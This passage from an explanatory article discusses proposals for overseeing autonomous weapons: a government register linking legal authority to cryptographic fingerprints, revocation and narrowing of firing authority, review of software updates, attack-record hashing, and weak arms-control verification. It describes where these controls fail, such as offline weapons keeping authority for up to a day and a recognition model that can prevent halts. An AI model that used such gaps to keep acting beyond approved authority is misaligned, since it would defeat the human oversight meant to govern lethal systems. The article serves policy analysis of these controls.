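Blycha and colleagues propose testing each of a weapon's acts against signed legal clauses and keeping a government register of weapon systems. Each entry would tie a system's legal authority to a cryptographic record of its exact state, and would note whether its AI model is fixed, changes by version or depends on its supplier's assurance. If a check found that the system had changed since its legal review, the software would revoke or narrow the system's authority, depending on the rules its owner had signed. If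 the weapon had a suitable chip, revoking its authority would physically stop it from firing.

Unlike sealed records, the register could stop a weapon before its next attack. However, a change would go unnoticed until the next check, and a weapon out of contact wouldn't receive the revocation and would keep its authority until it reached limits set in advance. If those limits allowed 24 hours, the weapon could keep firing for up to a day with a threshold that nobody had approved.

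The register is more useful to a national reviewer than to another state, because each country would run its own. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't test whether a register publishes every record it holds.

For a defensive gun, narrowing the authorization to fire is safer than letting it lapse completely. Even an update that corrected a spelling mistake on the operator's screen would change the software's fingerprint, and an automatic lapse could then disarm the base during an attack. The rules could instead require the operator to approve each shot until a reviewer had examined the update.

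If the gun gets new software every week and a review takes three weeks, the reviewer will always be approving a version the gun no longer runs. Engineers can reduce the work by giving the halt logic and its limits a separate fingerprint. If only four of 52 updates in a year change that part, only those four need a full review. But a new recognition model outside that part can still prevent a halt by giving birds higher scores, so the other 48 updates need at least a short automatic test of every halt condition.

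### What exists today

Commercial computing uses signed updates, fingerprints, security chips and chained logs every day. Armed forces don't publish how far they apply them to halt settings. According to Altmann, armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, and adding hashes would cost little compared with the weapons. But the glass boxes are still a concept, which Altmann wants engineers to try in simulations first and then, with governments' help, on real hardware. Blycha and colleagues' register is also just a proposal.

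Political agreement may be harder to get than the equipment. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which let the United States and Russia check each other's nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

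Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate outside the UN talks and decide by vote, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. That treaty gained 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and they might stay out again. Altmann suggests a smaller step that needs no treaty: states could give the hashes of their attack records to an intermediary they trust. If a government later chose to release a recording, the intermediary could confirm that it was authentic.
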